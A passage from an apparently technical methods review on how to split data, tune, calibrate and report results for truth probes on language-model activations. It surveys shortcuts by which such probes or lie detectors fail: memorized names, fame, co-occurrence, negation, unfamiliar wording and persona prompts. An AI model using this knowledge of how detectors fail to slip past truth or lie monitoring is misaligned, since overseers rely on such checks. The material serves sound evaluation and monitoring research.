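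Dies and colleagues reuse these splits but describe them as having "entities kept exclusive across splits", a stronger condition than keeping pairs apart. The numbers of statements make this doubtful for countries. The three parts of City Locations add up to 7,252 statements, the size of the full dataset, so the split discarded nothing. Cities and countries could both be exclusive only if the researchers had drawn the wrong countries separately within each part, and no such step appears in the description of the dataset. The data are public, so anyone who uses these splits can compare the lists of names.

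### A published split that holds out relations

Wu and Wei split their truth dataset by relation. They started from Wikidata5M, a large collection of subject-relation-object facts, and selected relations in which a subject normally has only one correct object, because otherwise a swapped object might also be correct. They began with 38 relations and dropped one because they could find false objects for only 758 of its 1,657 subjects.

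Each subject has one true and one false statement in a relation, both written from the same template. For example, "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" is true, and "Bruce Darnell served in United States Marine Corps" is false. The two statements are a minimal pair because they differ only in the object, which determines the label. The false object is always the true object of another subject in the same relation.

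To avoid a sample of mostly famous subjects, Wu and Wei chose subjects at different levels of fame, with at most 30,000 per relation. This produced 1,151,844 statements, including 36,000 in the test set. Some labels are probably wrong, because two of the relations are citizenship and spoken language, and a person can have more than one of each even if the database lists only one.

The same name can appear in several relations in this dataset. Three of the 37 templates take a country as the object ("is located in the country of", "is a citizen of" and "originates from the country of"), and several others take places where people were born, worked, died or were buried. The same person can therefore be the subject of several relations, some in the training data and some in the test data.

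Recurring subjects do less harm here than in a row-level split. The true and false statements about a person in a given relation are on the same side of the split, so any person's name in the training set appears equally often with each label. A recurring country can still appear more often with one label than the other, but the effect should be small if Wu and Wei drew false objects in proportion to how often each occurs in true statements.

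Recurring subject-object pairs are more worrying. Some relations nearly duplicate each other, such as "the language of" and "the original language of" a work, or "is owned by" and "is operated by". Two others, "follows" and "is followed by", are inverses, so the same fact can appear under both with its subject and object swapped. If one relation from such a group is in the training set and another is in the test set, the same true pair can appear in both sets. False pairs seldom recur because Wu and Wei drew them separately, so a pair repeated from training would be a sign that the statement is true.

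A researcher who holds out relations can prevent this by grouping relations that share many entity pairs, in either order, and keeping each group on one side of the split. Comparing the lists of pairs is enough to find these groups. Grouping leaves fewer than 37 independent relations, and that number matters more than the million statements for judging how well the result will apply to a new relation.

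### Data for tuning, layer choice and calibration

After training a probe, researchers usually choose a penalty for large weights, a layer, and perhaps a threshold or a way to convert scores into probabilities. The data used to make these choices should contain entities that were not in the training data, for the same reason that the test data should.

Levy and colleagues had taken their validation pairs from the training side of the split. Shwartz and colleagues noticed that settings chosen this way did worse on the test words, so they gave HypeNET's validation set its own vocabulary.

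Suppose, as an invented example, that a truth probe's validation data contains paraphrases of training statements. With a weak penalty, the probe scores 94% on the paraphrases and would score 78% on new entities. With a strong penalty, the figures are 88% and 85%. The researcher chooses the weak penalty, and an entity-disjoint test then gives 78%. That is a fair estimate for the chosen probe, but the researcher has discarded a better probe. If siblings have opposite labels, shared entities can instead make a good setting look bad. The same errors can affect the choice of layer, as in the earlier example with early and middle layers.

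In a dataset of fixed word pairs, separate vocabularies for three sets are expensive. Shwartz and colleagues kept 28,295 of their 70,679 pairs, or 40%, because they had to discard every pair whose words belonged to different sets. Simple arithmetic predicts almost exactly this loss. If a set gets a share s of the words at random, it keeps about s² of the pairs. To end up with pairs in the proportions 70/25/5, the words therefore have to be divided in proportion to the square roots of these numbers, and the share of pairs that survives is

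1 / (√0.70 + √0.25 + √0.05)² = 0.41

Researchers building truth datasets can mostly avoid this problem by drawing false objects from within each set. Another option is to rotate the validation data. The researcher divides the training entities into five groups, trains on four and validates on the fifth, and repeats this until each group has been used for validation. They then choose the setting with the best average validation score and train the final probe on all five groups. Here too, each false statement needs an object from its own group.

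For a relation-disjoint test, the validation data should contain relations that are absent from the fitting data. Wu and Wei tried eight penalties at five or more depths for their simpler probe, which gives at least 40 settings. They scored each random seed only once on the test set, so the test scores could not influence which setting they chose. With that many settings, validating on relations from the fitting data could easily favour a setting that works well on those relations but poorly on others.

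Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad use conformal prediction, which outputs a set of possible labels rather than a single one. The method uses the calibration data to measure how poorly the correct label can fit the probe's output, and then decides which labels to include for a new statement. With their settings, the set contains the correct label at least 90% of the time on average. For this guarantee to hold, the split must also make the calibration and test data exchangeable, which means roughly that the order of the statements, and so which ones are used for calibration and which for testing, makes no statistical difference.

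Shared entities can break the exchangeability of calibration and test data. Suppose the calibration statements mention training cities and the test statements do not. If memorizing those cities helps the probe on the calibration data, it appears more reliable than it is, so the label sets are too small and fewer than 90% of them contain the right label. If memorization hurts, the sets are too large, and the probe of Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, which abstains when a set has more than one label, abstains too often. They apply the same pair rule to their calibration and test data, so the two may well be exchangeable. But the 90% guarantee then applies to a mixture of familiar and new cities, not to new cities alone.

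Dies and colleagues use the same calibration data to fit the conversion from scores to probabilities separately at each layer and to choose the layer whose probabilities best fit the calibration labels. The conversion has only about a dozen parameters, so it can hardly memorize cities, and neither step uses the test data. The main drawback is that the best of up to 80 layers will look somewhat better on the calibration data than it really is. Using separate entities for the two steps would avoid this.

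### Confidence intervals that count entities

In a test set of 600 statements about 300 cities, the results are not independent of each other. If the model knows little about a country, the probe may fail on many of the statements about its cities. The usual formula for a confidence interval assumes independence, so it gives an interval that is too narrow.

The size of the error depends on the number of statements per entity, m, and on ρ, the correlation between the probe's successes on two statements about the same entity. The variance of the accuracy is larger than the usual formula gives by a factor of

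1 + (m − 1) × ρ

In the example above, the test side has 30 countries with 20 statements each. Suppose the probe is 90% accurate. Treating the statements as independent gives a 95% interval of about ±2.4 points. With a within-country correlation of 0.1, the variance is 2.9 times as large and the interval widens to about ±4.1 points. The 600 statements give about as much precision as 207 independent ones.

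A researcher does not need to estimate ρ. They can resample entities instead:

1. Draw 30 countries from the 30 test countries at random, with replacement, so that some occur more than once and others not at all.
2. Collect all the statements about the cities of each drawn country, repeating them if the country was drawn more than once.
3. Compute the probe's accuracy or AUC on this collection.
4. Repeat these steps a few thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

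This method is not exact for city statements because each false statement involves a second country. The false statement that places Riga in Estonia is grouped with Latvia in the resampling, although the probe's error may come from how it handles Estonia. A cautious solution is to repeat the calculation with statements grouped by the country they mention and report the wider of the two intervals.

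Resampling the test entities also leaves the probe unchanged, so it does not show how much the result depends on which countries were in training. To measure that, the researcher has to split the countries at random several times, then retrain and test the probe on each split.

With held-out relations, there may be too few relations for these methods to work well. Wu and Wei use three random seeds for each result. The seed changes which training statements are drawn and, for one kind of probe, the order of those statements. The test set stays the same, so agreement between seeds does not show that the result would hold for other relations. When the test set has only a few relations, a separate score for each is more informative than an interval.

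### A checklist for the split

- Decide what the probe should work on (new statements, new entities or new relations) and choose the holding unit to match.
- Merge aliases, identical names and names that share a rare word.
- If relations are the holding unit, group those that share many pairs, including inverses.
- Assign whole groups of entities to the training, tuning, calibration and test data.
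- Draw the false objects within each part, then write the negations, paraphrases and compound statements.
- Check that no entity, in either slot, occurs in more than one part.
- Count the true and false statements in each part, both in total and for each name.
- Run the names-only baselines again on the finished split and investigate any result far from 50%.
- Choose the penalty, layer and threshold on entities that the probe did not train on.
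- Compute confidence intervals by resampling entities, and repeat the split with several random assignments.
- Publish the entity lists and report the number of entities and relations in each part, as well as the number of statements.

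## What truth probes score on unseen entities and relations

Testing a probe on entities absent from its training data can lower its AUC by almost nothing or by more than 0.20, depending on the probe and on what its labels record. A probe on a 72-billion-parameter model reached an AUC of 0.94 on relations absent from training. The tests below are ordered from those that reuse every training fact to those that reuse no training relation.

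### The same facts in new wording

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, asked whether all language models have a consistent truth direction. Their statements cover animal classes, cities, chemical symbols, inventors, Spanish translations and general facts. They trained four probes on each of eight Llama models with 7 to 70 billion parameters: a logistic regression, a linear support vector machine, a mass-mean probe and a small neural network. All four probes read the last token.

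In one experiment, four probes were trained on 70% of the animal statements and tested on the other 30%. On Llama-3.1-8B, all four had an AUC of 1.0. With random weights in the same model, the AUCs fell to between 0.50 and 0.58. The paper concludes that the truth direction comes from the model's training, not from the probes.

Their description of the split gives only the proportions, so the same animal may appear in both the training and test sets. The run with random weights partly addresses this. A model with random weights can still distinguish tokens, as Marks's shuffled model did, so it serves as a rough names-only baseline. Its scores near 0.5 suggest that the names alone did not predict the labels. The baseline is rough because a random model may carry the names to the last token less clearly than a trained one does. The AUC of 1.0 also limits how much memorization could have affected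 the result, because memorized names would have lowered the score if each animal has one true and one false statement.

In a harder test, Bao and colleagues trained probes on plain statements and tested them on the statements' negations, counting any AUC above 0.5 as a success. The probes failed on all six topics with Llama-2-7B and its chat version. They succeeded on four topics with the Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B models, on five with Llama-3.1-70B, and on all six with its instruction-tuned version. Bao and colleagues attribute the failures to the models and argue that more capable models represent truth more consistently.

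Every fact in this test also occurs in training with the opposite label, so memorizing pairs would push the AUC towards 0. Memorization could therefore explain some of the failures but not the successes.

This does not contradict the claim about capability, because names affect a probe most when the truth signal is weak. Bao and colleagues have separate evidence that the signal is weak in Llama-2-7B. At each layer, they compared the variance between true and false statements with the variance within each group, and found a clear peak only for Spanish translations. Training a probe on plain statements about one set of cities and testing it on negated statements about another would be one way to distinguish the two explanations. The threshold for success is also low, since a probe passes with an AUC of 0.55, which is barely better than chance.

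They then trained probes on all the single statements, plain and negated, and tested them on statements joined by "and" or "or", using Llama-3.1-8B. All the probes had AUCs above 0.5, and for three topics they did better on "and" than on "or". Here too, the training data cover all the facts in the test data.

This test gives little evidence about memorization, because a probe that had memorized labels and a probe that reads the truth of each part separately would both get a perfect score. Suppose the probe's score for a joined statement is the sum of two memorized labels, +1 for a true part and −1 for a false one. The sum is 2 when both parts are true, 0 when one is and −2 when neither is. An "and" statement is true only at 2, and an "or" statement is true at 2 and at 0. In both cases every true statement outscores every false one, so the AUC is 1.0 although neither the probe nor the model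 has interpreted "and" or "or". Because training includes the negations, the probe would have to memorize each pair together with the absence of "not", which is harder than memorizing the pair alone.

### The same questions with two splits

*When the Wrong Key Wins* measures this more directly by scoring two methods on ScientistQA twice, once with all questions about a person on the same side of the split and once with questions assigned at random. Each question describes a scientist, and the model chooses which of two named people fits. The label records whether the model chose correctly, so these classifiers detect the model's errors and do not judge statements written by others.

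One method is a small neural network that reads a middle-layer activation, as many truth probes do. The other, which the paper introduces, blanks out two words of the question at a time and measures how much the model's preference for its chosen answer changes. It then deletes the most influential words and repeats the measurement. A logistic regression takes 127 numbers as input, of which 47 describe these changes and 80 are compressed activations.

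The table gives the AUCs. For the "known" questions, the researchers had checked separately that the model has the relevant facts.

| Model and questions | Perturbation, people kept apart | Perturbation, random split | Network, people kept apart | Network, random split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, known | .908 | .917 | .765 | .904 |
| Llama, all | .794 | .819 | .626 | .808 |
| Mistral, known | .824 | .846 | .681 | .867 |
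| Mistral, all | .739 | .789 | .585 | .788 |
| Qwen, known | .861 | .887 | .713 | .863 |
| Qwen, all | .720 | .768 | .565 | .783 |

The random split raises the perturbation method's score by 1 to 5 points and the network's by 14 to 22. It also changes which method scores higher. On the known questions for Mistral, the network leads by 2 points with a random split but trails by 14 when no person appears in both the training and test data.

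For Llama on the known questions, the network's score with people kept apart is .765 in the paper's table but .730 in its text, so the gain is either 14 or 17 points. The text also describes the audit as incomplete for Mistral and Qwen, although the table has values for both, so the Llama rows are safer to rely on. The AUCs shouldn't be read as accuracies, since in the paper's main results the perturbation method has an AUC of .910 on the known Llama questions but a balanced accuracy of .825.

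The researchers point out that the evaluation protocol changed along with the split. They used five-fold cross-validation, which tests on each fifth of the data in turn, for the scores with people kept apart, and single held-out sets for the random-split scores. This difference probably explains little of the network's gain. The random split gave the network no extra data, since it used 70% for training and 10% for validation, while five-fold cross-validation trains on 80%. Pooling the predictions of five separately trained classifiers can lower an AUC, because their scores may be on different scales, but the perturbation method went through a similar change of protocol and its scores moved by at most 5 points.

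The likelier cause is that the network learned which people the model gets wrong. Llama's 1,077 known questions cover 335 people, or about three questions per person. With three questions per person and a random 80/20 split, 96% of test questions are about someone who also appears in the training set. The model probably gets several questions about an obscure person wrong, so questions about the same person tend to share a label, and remembering the person helps the network predict it.

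City statements have the opposite structure, with one true and one false statement per city. The audit is therefore good evidence that shared entities can greatly increase a probe's accuracy, but we can't use it to determine how much to subtract from a published accuracy on city data.

Despite the audit's results, activations can still be useful for new people. In another comparison in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, a logistic regression on compressed activations, with no perturbation, had an AUC of .894 for Llama when no person appeared in both the training and test data. Its inputs included activations for both the answer the model chose and the one it rejected. Compression may have removed much of what identifies a person, or the rejected answer may have supplied useful evidence, but the comparison does not separate these explanations.

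### From scientists to athletes, musicians and buildings

Splitting the data by person still leaves scientists in both the training and test sets. The researchers therefore also trained probes on ScientistQA and tested them, without retraining or adjustment, on 849 questions about athletes, musicians and buildings, 686 of which Llama had answered correctly. The table compares the perturbation method with the activation network and with SAPLMA, a small neural network that Azaria and Mitchell introduced in 2023 to classify true and false statements.

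| Method | AUC, trained on known questions | AUC, trained on all questions |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | .931 | .923 |
| Activation network | .677 | .598 |
| SAPLMA | .606 | .610 |

The activation network trained on known questions has an AUC of .904 when the training and test questions share people, .730 or .765 when the test questions are about new scientists, and .677 when they are about new kinds of entity. Most of the drop comes from testing on new people. The further drop for new kinds of entity may be close to zero, because the network's AUC was .753 on a different set of 477 questions about athletes, musicians and buildings.

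The new questions may also be easier to judge. The perturbation method scored higher on them than on new scientists, which a change of topic alone would not explain. The researchers suggest that the set contains many famous people and buildings. It is also limited to questions where the model knows both candidates. The researchers do not claim that shared people alone explain the gap between the methods.

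SAPLMA did not do much better on new scientists, with AUCs of .671 on the known questions and .657 on all questions. The label here is whether an answer was right, so these scores are weak evidence of how well SAPLMA classifies statements, the task it was built for.

### Unseen topics and datasets

Memorized names cannot easily explain a probe's success on a topic whose names do not occur in its training data. The same is true of Marks and Tegmark's test, which applied a direction trained on cities to Spanish words.

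Bao and colleagues trained probes on all their single statements and tested them on questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, and TriviaQA, a quiz dataset. They took 50 questions from each MMLU subject, 2,850 in all, each with the right answer and one wrong one. For TriviaQA, they had Llama-3.1-8B produce 20 answers to each question. They report that the probes generalized effectively to question answering. Labels memorized for cities or chemical symbols could affect only the questions that mention them, so this result is stronger evidence against memorization than their tests with "not", "and" and "or".

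Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad evaluated probes on 16 language models with their datasets of cities, drugs and word definitions, and found that common probing methods do not give a reliable direction that transfers. In some settings, these probes did worse than asking the model whether a statement was true.

The two studies apply different standards. Bao and colleagues sort statements and answers into true and false, and in their logical tests they count any AUC above 0.5 as a success. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also include statements about invented places, drugs and words, which are neither true nor false. An ordinary probe has only those two labels, so it has to classify "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate" as true or false, and they found that it often does so with high confidence. A probe could therefore rank real facts well enough to meet the first standard but fail the second by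 confidently labeling statements about invented things.

A failure to transfer is also weak evidence of memorization. A probe that has memorized cities should fail on drugs because it has nothing to reuse there, but so should a probe that has learned a rule about all cities, including new ones. Distinguishing the two requires testing the probe on new cities as well as drugs. If it does well on new cities and badly on drugs, memorized names don't explain the failure.

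### Unseen relations

The largest test of new relations comes from Wu and Wei, who trained probes on some Wikidata relations and tested them on others. Their main probe reads every layer at every token and uses the highest smoothed token score as the statement's score. They measured probe error (1 − AUC), so guessing gives 0.5.

With a million labels, the error fell from 0.18 on the 0.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 to 0.056 on the 72-billion-parameter version. In other words, the AUC rose from 0.82 to 0.944. The errors of the seven model sizes lie close to the curve

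error = 0.147 × N^(−0.216)

where N is the number of parameters in billions. Each doubling of the model's size therefore multiplies the error by about 0.86. The trend holds in four other families of models, though its strength varies. Doubling the size multiplies the error by 0.76 for Qwen3.5 but only by 0.93 for Ministral-3.

Larger models also needed fewer labels. The second column of the table gives the number of labels at which the error had fallen halfway from 0.5 to its lowest expected value.

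| Qwen2.5 model | Labels to cover half the distance | Labels for an AUC of 0.80 | Labels for an AUC of 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 8,200 | 310,000 | Not reached |
| 1.5B | 2,000 | 11,000 | Not reached |
| 3B | 980 | 3,100 | Not reached |
| 7B | 2,100 | 6,200 | Not reached |
| 14B | 850 | 2,100 | 17,000 |
| 32B | 1,400 | 4,700 | 9,900 |
| 72B | 240 | 480 | 2,900 |

A simpler probe, which reads one layer at the last token, did better with few labels than the probe that reads every layer. It scored 28 points higher on the 72B model with 32 labels. With a million labels, the two probes were within half a point on the 32B and 72B models, but the probe that reads every layer scored 8 points higher on the smallest model. On large models, the simpler probe is therefore enough to get a good score on unseen relations.

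### What memorized pairs can explain

A probe could still benefit from remembered pairs because this dataset contains near-duplicate relations. Wu and Wei's published test examples include "The original language of" a work and "is operated by", and the near-duplicates of these relations may be in the training data.

The label counts limit how large that gain can be for the 72B model. Its probe already has an AUC of 0.90 when trained on a random sample of 2,900 of the 1.1 million available statements. Even if every test pair had a counterpart somewhere in the training data, that sample would contain, on average, only about one in 380 of those counterparts, so memorized pairs can have contributed almost nothing to the AUC.

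Increasing the number of labels from 2,900 to a million brings nearly all the recurring pairs into training, and the error falls from 0.10 to 0.056. Memorization could account for some of that drop, but a sound probe also improves with more labels.

The same argument is much weaker for the smallest model. With 8,200 labels, under 1% of the training data, its error would be about 0.34. Most of the drop from 0.34 to 0.18 happens as the recurring pairs enter training. Memorization could have contributed to this 16-point drop, although nothing in the data shows that it did. Grouping similar relations before splitting, then retraining on the 0.5B model, would show whether it did.

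Memorization is also a poor explanation for the trend with model size. Every model gets the same statements with the same names, so any advantage from recurring pairs would have to come from the probe's ability to store them. That ability does grow with the model, because larger models have longer activations and more layers. The probe that reads every layer has 21,504 weights on the smallest Qwen2.5 model and 655,360 on the largest. Three other results from Wu and Wei make this an unlikely cause:

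- The larger probes need fewer labels, whereas a probe that learned pair by pair would need about as many as before.
- Adding a hidden layer of 256 units to the simpler probe changed its AUC by only about 0.001 on average across 13 models, even with a million labels.
- The error fell as the OLMo-3 models went through pretraining, while the size of the probe stayed the same.

The last result is the most persuasive because the names, the labels and the number of weights stay constant, and only what the model has learned changes. It does not rule out memorization completely, because a more fully trained model might also identify names more clearly.

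Much of the remaining error probably comes from facts that the models do not know. Wu and Wei built a second dataset from the same statements, in which a user makes the claim, an assistant agrees with it, and the probe has to detect whether the claim is false. They kept only the facts for which a 0.5B model had judged both the true and the false version correctly, about 12% of the pairs, and held out the same relations. On the 72B model, the probe reached an AUC of 0.95 with about 2,200 labels, whereas on the original statements it did not reach 0.95 with a million. The filter may also have favoured pairs whose false version is implausible, which would make the task easier for another reason. Still, a low score on unseen relations can mean that the model lacks the facts, so the shortfall is not necessarily all due to removing memorized names.

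### Reading a score when the split is only "70/30" or "80/20"

Many papers give only the proportions of their split, which do not show whether rows or whole groups were held out. Phrases such as "held-out statements" and "five-fold cross-validation" do not show this either, and "stratified" means only that both sides have similar shares of each label. Unless a paper or its code mentions groups, a row-level split is the safest assumption. In the Python library scikit-learn, StratifiedKFold splits the data by row, while StratifiedGroupKFold keeps groups together.

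No standard correction converts a row-level score into a score on new entities. In the ScientistQA audit, Llama's random-split scores alone were not enough to tell which of the two methods depended on having the same people in the training and test data.

The structure of the dataset is more informative than the proportions, and a few example statements are often enough to reveal it.

| Structure of the data | How to read a row-level score |
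|---|---|
| Each subject occurs in one statement | Memorized subjects cannot affect it, but objects may recur |
| Each subject has one true and one false statement | A high score is probably not inflated by memorized subjects, and a low score may be too low |
| Each pair occurs in several wordings with the same label | Treat it as an upper limit for new pairs |
| The label describes the entity, or the model's success with it | Treat it as an upper limit for new entities |
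| A statement and its negation both occur | Memorized pairs probably lower it |

Suppose a paper reports 96% accuracy on an 80/20 split of plain city statements, with one true and one false statement for each city. A probe that only memorized cities would be expected to score 10%, so memorizing cities cannot explain the 96%. The reader should next check whether some countries occur mostly in true statements. If the dataset had five wordings of every statement, however, a probe that only memorized city-country pairs would score above 99%, and the 96% would be almost no evidence of accuracy on new cities.

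If the same paper reports a good score on a topic with different names, that is evidence that the probe has learned more than names, however the paper splits the data within each topic. A score near chance when the model's weights are random is also some evidence of this. A good score on negations or compound statements is weaker evidence if the test reuses the training facts, for the reasons given above.

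If the data are public, a reader can check whether a probe relies on memorized entities. Training a classifier on the names alone takes seconds because it does not require the language model. Repeating the probe with no entity shared between the training and test sets requires the activations, but a model with a few billion parameters can compute these quickly for 1,500 short statements. When neither the data nor the entity lists are available, the reported accuracy applies only to further statements about the entities the probe was trained on.

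## What a probe can still exploit when no entity is shared

An entity-disjoint split stops a probe from reusing the labels of names it has seen, but the probe can still use what new names have in common with old ones. Similarly, classifiers of word pairs could still recognize category words after a vocabulary split. A truth probe can score well on unseen entities by using their similarity to training entities, how well known they are, the association between subject and object, or a pattern in the training sentences, such as the absence of "not".

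### Cities that resemble training cities

Language models tend to represent similar things with similar vectors, so the activation for Lyon is probably close to those for Marseille and Toulouse. Suppose a subject-disjoint split puts Marseille and Toulouse in the training set and Lyon in the test set, with France in both. If activations contain a component that represents a French city paired with France, the probe can learn from Marseille and Toulouse that this component indicates "true", then apply it to Lyon. The probe would classify Lyon correctly, but it may have learned a separate match for each country instead of a general signal of truth.

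If the training and test sets also share no countries, the probe can no longer use a match it learned for France, but it may still have learned that European cities go with European countries. Suppose 100 countries fall into five equal regions, and the researcher draws each false country at random from the other 99. Only 19% of the false statements then name a country in the right region. A probe that checks only whether the city and country are in the same region gets every true statement right and 81% of the false ones, for an accuracy of about 90%.

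To test whether a probe only checks that the city and country are in the same region, the researcher can draw the false countries from the city's own region, as in "Riga is in Estonia". Such a probe then calls every statement true and scores 50%. Neighbouring countries are also harder for the language model to tell apart, so it is best to keep only cities for which the model picks the right country when given both options.

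There is little direct evidence of this shortcut in truth probes. The closest is in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), where Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's neural-network probes on LLaMA-30B, training on six topics and testing on a seventh. At the last layer, accuracy was 97% on capitals and 87% on cities, but 72% to 83% on the other five topics. Levinstein and Herrmann attribute part of the high score on capitals to substantial overlap with the cities data. This shows that a closely related training topic can inflate a "new topic" score, but not whether the inflation comes from similar places or identical ones.

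### Famous names

Activations also reflect how often a name occurred in the model's training text. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) cites several studies that found linear traces of this frequency. If the true statements in a dataset mention better-known entities than the false ones, a probe can use fame to predict the label. The "cities" design avoids this for subjects, because each city has one true and one false statement. The problem remains in datasets that label a model's own answers as right or wrong, because models answer questions about famous people more accurately.

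To measure the effect, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, gave two models 12,293 unfinished sentences built from Wikidata, such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of", and marked each completion right or wrong. For each prompt, they then blocked the model's attention to the subject's name and measured how much its predictions changed. They called an error "associated" if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and "unassociated" otherwise. Examples are giving Chicago as Obama's birthplace, an associated error because the two names often occur together, and giving Portland as the birthplace of the little-known Brenda Johnston, an unassociated one.

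The table shows the AUC for distinguishing correct answers from each kind of error. The first three rows are trained probes, and the last two use a single number each.

| Input | LLaMA, unassociated | LLaMA, associated | Mistral, unassociated | Mistral, associated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last token's activation | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.63 |
| Subject's activation | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Attention to the subject | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.58 |
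| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| Subject's Wikipedia page views | 0.87 | 0.48 | 0.84 | 0.52 |

Page views alone, which require no access to the model, score 0.87 on LLaMA's unassociated errors, close to the best probe's 0.93. Unassociated errors made up 94% of the answers about the least-viewed subjects and 34% of those about the most-viewed. Using different people for training and testing would not remove this cue, because people in the test set would still differ in fame. Fame may therefore explain part of the probes' scores on new scientists in the ScientistQA audit.

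A probe can also detect that a name is familiar to a model even when the model cannot answer questions about it. In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026), a study of Polish language models, probes separated known entities from invented ones with an AUC of 0.99 to 1.00 at every model size. Yet by the strictest standard, the smallest model answered none of the 42 questions about the known entities correctly.

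A researcher can test whether a probe relies on an entity's fame by training a baseline on popularity alone, and by checking whether the probe's score rises with popularity among statements with the same label. One measure of popularity may not be enough, since *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.335 between an entity's page views and how often its name occurs in Wikipedia's text.

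### Names that often occur together

"Toronto" and "Canada" often occur together, and a model trained to predict the next word will learn this association. A probe that reads only its strength will score "Toronto is the capital of Canada" as highly as "Toronto is in Canada".

Zhang, Li and Wu (2024), in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, showed that a model can learn an association without learning the fact. They invented names for countries and their capitals, made each capital famous for a real animal such as the lion, then fine-tuned models on one of two texts. One text stated each fact outright in ten wordings. The other conveyed it indirectly, for example by giving several cities a colour each and then stating the colour of a country's capital, so that the right city occurred with the country no more often than the wrong ones did. They measured two ratios:

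comparison ratio = P(right city | "The capital of X is") / P(other city | "The capital of X is")

negation ratio = P(right city | "The capital of X is") / P(right city | "The capital of X is not")

A model that has learned the fact should have a high comparison ratio and a high negation ratio. After training on the direct statements, the comparison ratio was high but the negation ratio was close to 1, so the model predicted the city almost regardless of whether the sentence contained "not". LLaMA-3-8B answered every simple question about these facts correctly, but only 39% of the questions that required combining two facts. After training on the indirect text, it answered 93% of those questions correctly. These tests measured a model's outputs after fine-tuning on a handful of facts, rather than probing for facts from its original training.

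Cheang and colleagues' results bear more directly on probes. On LLaMA's associated errors, the AUC of the last-token probe falls from 0.93 to 0.69. They conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling stored knowledge, not whether its output is true. Part of the contrast follows from their definitions, because they sorted errors by how strongly the subject influenced the prediction, and that influence also shapes the activations. An AUC of 0.69 is also well above chance.

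A more serious problem is that the probes were tested on the model's own answers. If a model has stored the wrong birthplace for someone, a probe that accurately reads what the model represents as true should classify that birthplace as correct. The result is therefore good evidence that such probes miss an important class of errors, but weaker evidence that the model has no truth signal apart from association. Distinguishing a missing truth signal from a stored error requires false statements about facts the model recalls correctly.

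A pooled score can hide this weakness. Only 16% of LLaMA's errors were associated, so a probe with an AUC of 0.69 on associated errors and 0.93 on the others would have an AUC of about 0.89 on the natural mixture.

The clearest test crosses truth with association:

| | Strongly associated | Weakly associated |
|---|---|---|
| True | Toronto is in Canada. | Toronto is north of Bissau. |
| False | Toronto is the capital of Canada. | Toronto is in Poland. |

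A probe that uses only association classifies statements in the top-left and bottom-right cells correctly and gets the other two cells wrong. In most datasets of simple facts, almost all statements fall in the two cells it gets right. If those cells hold 95% of the statements, the probe is 95% accurate.

Falsehoods that people once widely believed are another source of plausible false statements. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) uses them, and acknowledges that its truth probes may track coherence or likelihood rather than truth. A probe that separated an era's accepted falsehoods from its other falsehoods was nearly perpendicular to the truth probe. This is only weak evidence that the two probes track different things, because most pairs of directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular.

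A prompt can also make a falsehood likely. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026), three models answered questions in the role of someone who rejects established facts, such as a conspiracy theorist. Many of the eight published probes tested on the 8,916 answers failed, particularly when the right and wrong answers were given under the same persona prompt.

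### Sentences that resemble training text

Even the model's own signal may depend on familiar wording. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, rewrote true and false statements with typos, stray punctuation, unusual word order, negation or translation. They measured how unfamiliar each version was by its perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−average log-probability of each token, given the tokens before it)

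Predictable text has low perplexity. New probes were trained and tested on each version of the text, so training on different wording could not explain a low score. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the AUC started at 0.96 or more on simple statements and fell as perplexity rose. The 70-billion-parameter version lost accuracy fastest of all the models compared.

They conclude that representations of truth rely on superficial resemblance to training text. The evidence for the decline is convincing, but its cause is less certain. A typo in "Riga" may prevent the model from recognizing the city. Translation into French or Spanish lowered the AUC without measurably raising perplexity, so perplexity cannot be the whole explanation. Whatever the cause, a probe can pass an entity-disjoint test on tidy statements and still fail on new entities in less familiar wording. Probe builders can detect this failure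 by rewriting the test statements.

### Negated statements

In plain statements, "this statement is true" and "this subject and object belong together" always coincide. Adding "not" separates them.

Levinstein and Herrmann tested this in two ways. In one, they trained probes on plain statements about six topics and tested them on negated statements about a seventh. In the other, they also trained the probes on plain statements about the seventh topic and negated statements about another topic. The table gives the range of accuracies over three late layers.

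| Topic | Plain statements | Negated, topic absent from training | Negated, plain versions in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83% | 37–41% | 53–60% |
| Companies | 72–77% | 43–56% | 57–63% |

About half of the negated statements were true, so five of the six scores in the third column are below chance. These scores are stronger evidence against the probes than the failures Bao and colleagues found on Llama-2-7B, because memorized pairs could have lowered the Llama-2-7B scores. The facts tested in the third column were absent from training, so memorization cannot explain why the probes scored below chance on them. It could explain part of the weakness in the last column, where the plain versions were in training.

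Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler proposed an explanation in *Truth is Universal* (2024). As *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) summarizes it, a direction learned from plain statements mixes a general truth direction with one that depends on negation. Let τ be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be +1 for a plain statement and −1 for a negated one. If g is the general direction and q the one that depends on negation, the relevant part of the activation is

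τ·g + τ·p·q

The product τ·p is +1 whenever the two entities belong together, whether or not the statement contains "not", so q encodes the match between them. In plain statements p is always 1, and a mass-mean probe learns the direction g + q. If g and q are perpendicular, its score on a negated statement is proportional to

τ × (|g|² − |q|²)

When q is longer than g, the probe gets every negated statement wrong. If the training data has equal numbers of plain and negated statements, q cancels out of the average and the probe learns only g. With this approach, the classifier in *Truth is Universal* distinguished simple true and false statements with 94% accuracy.

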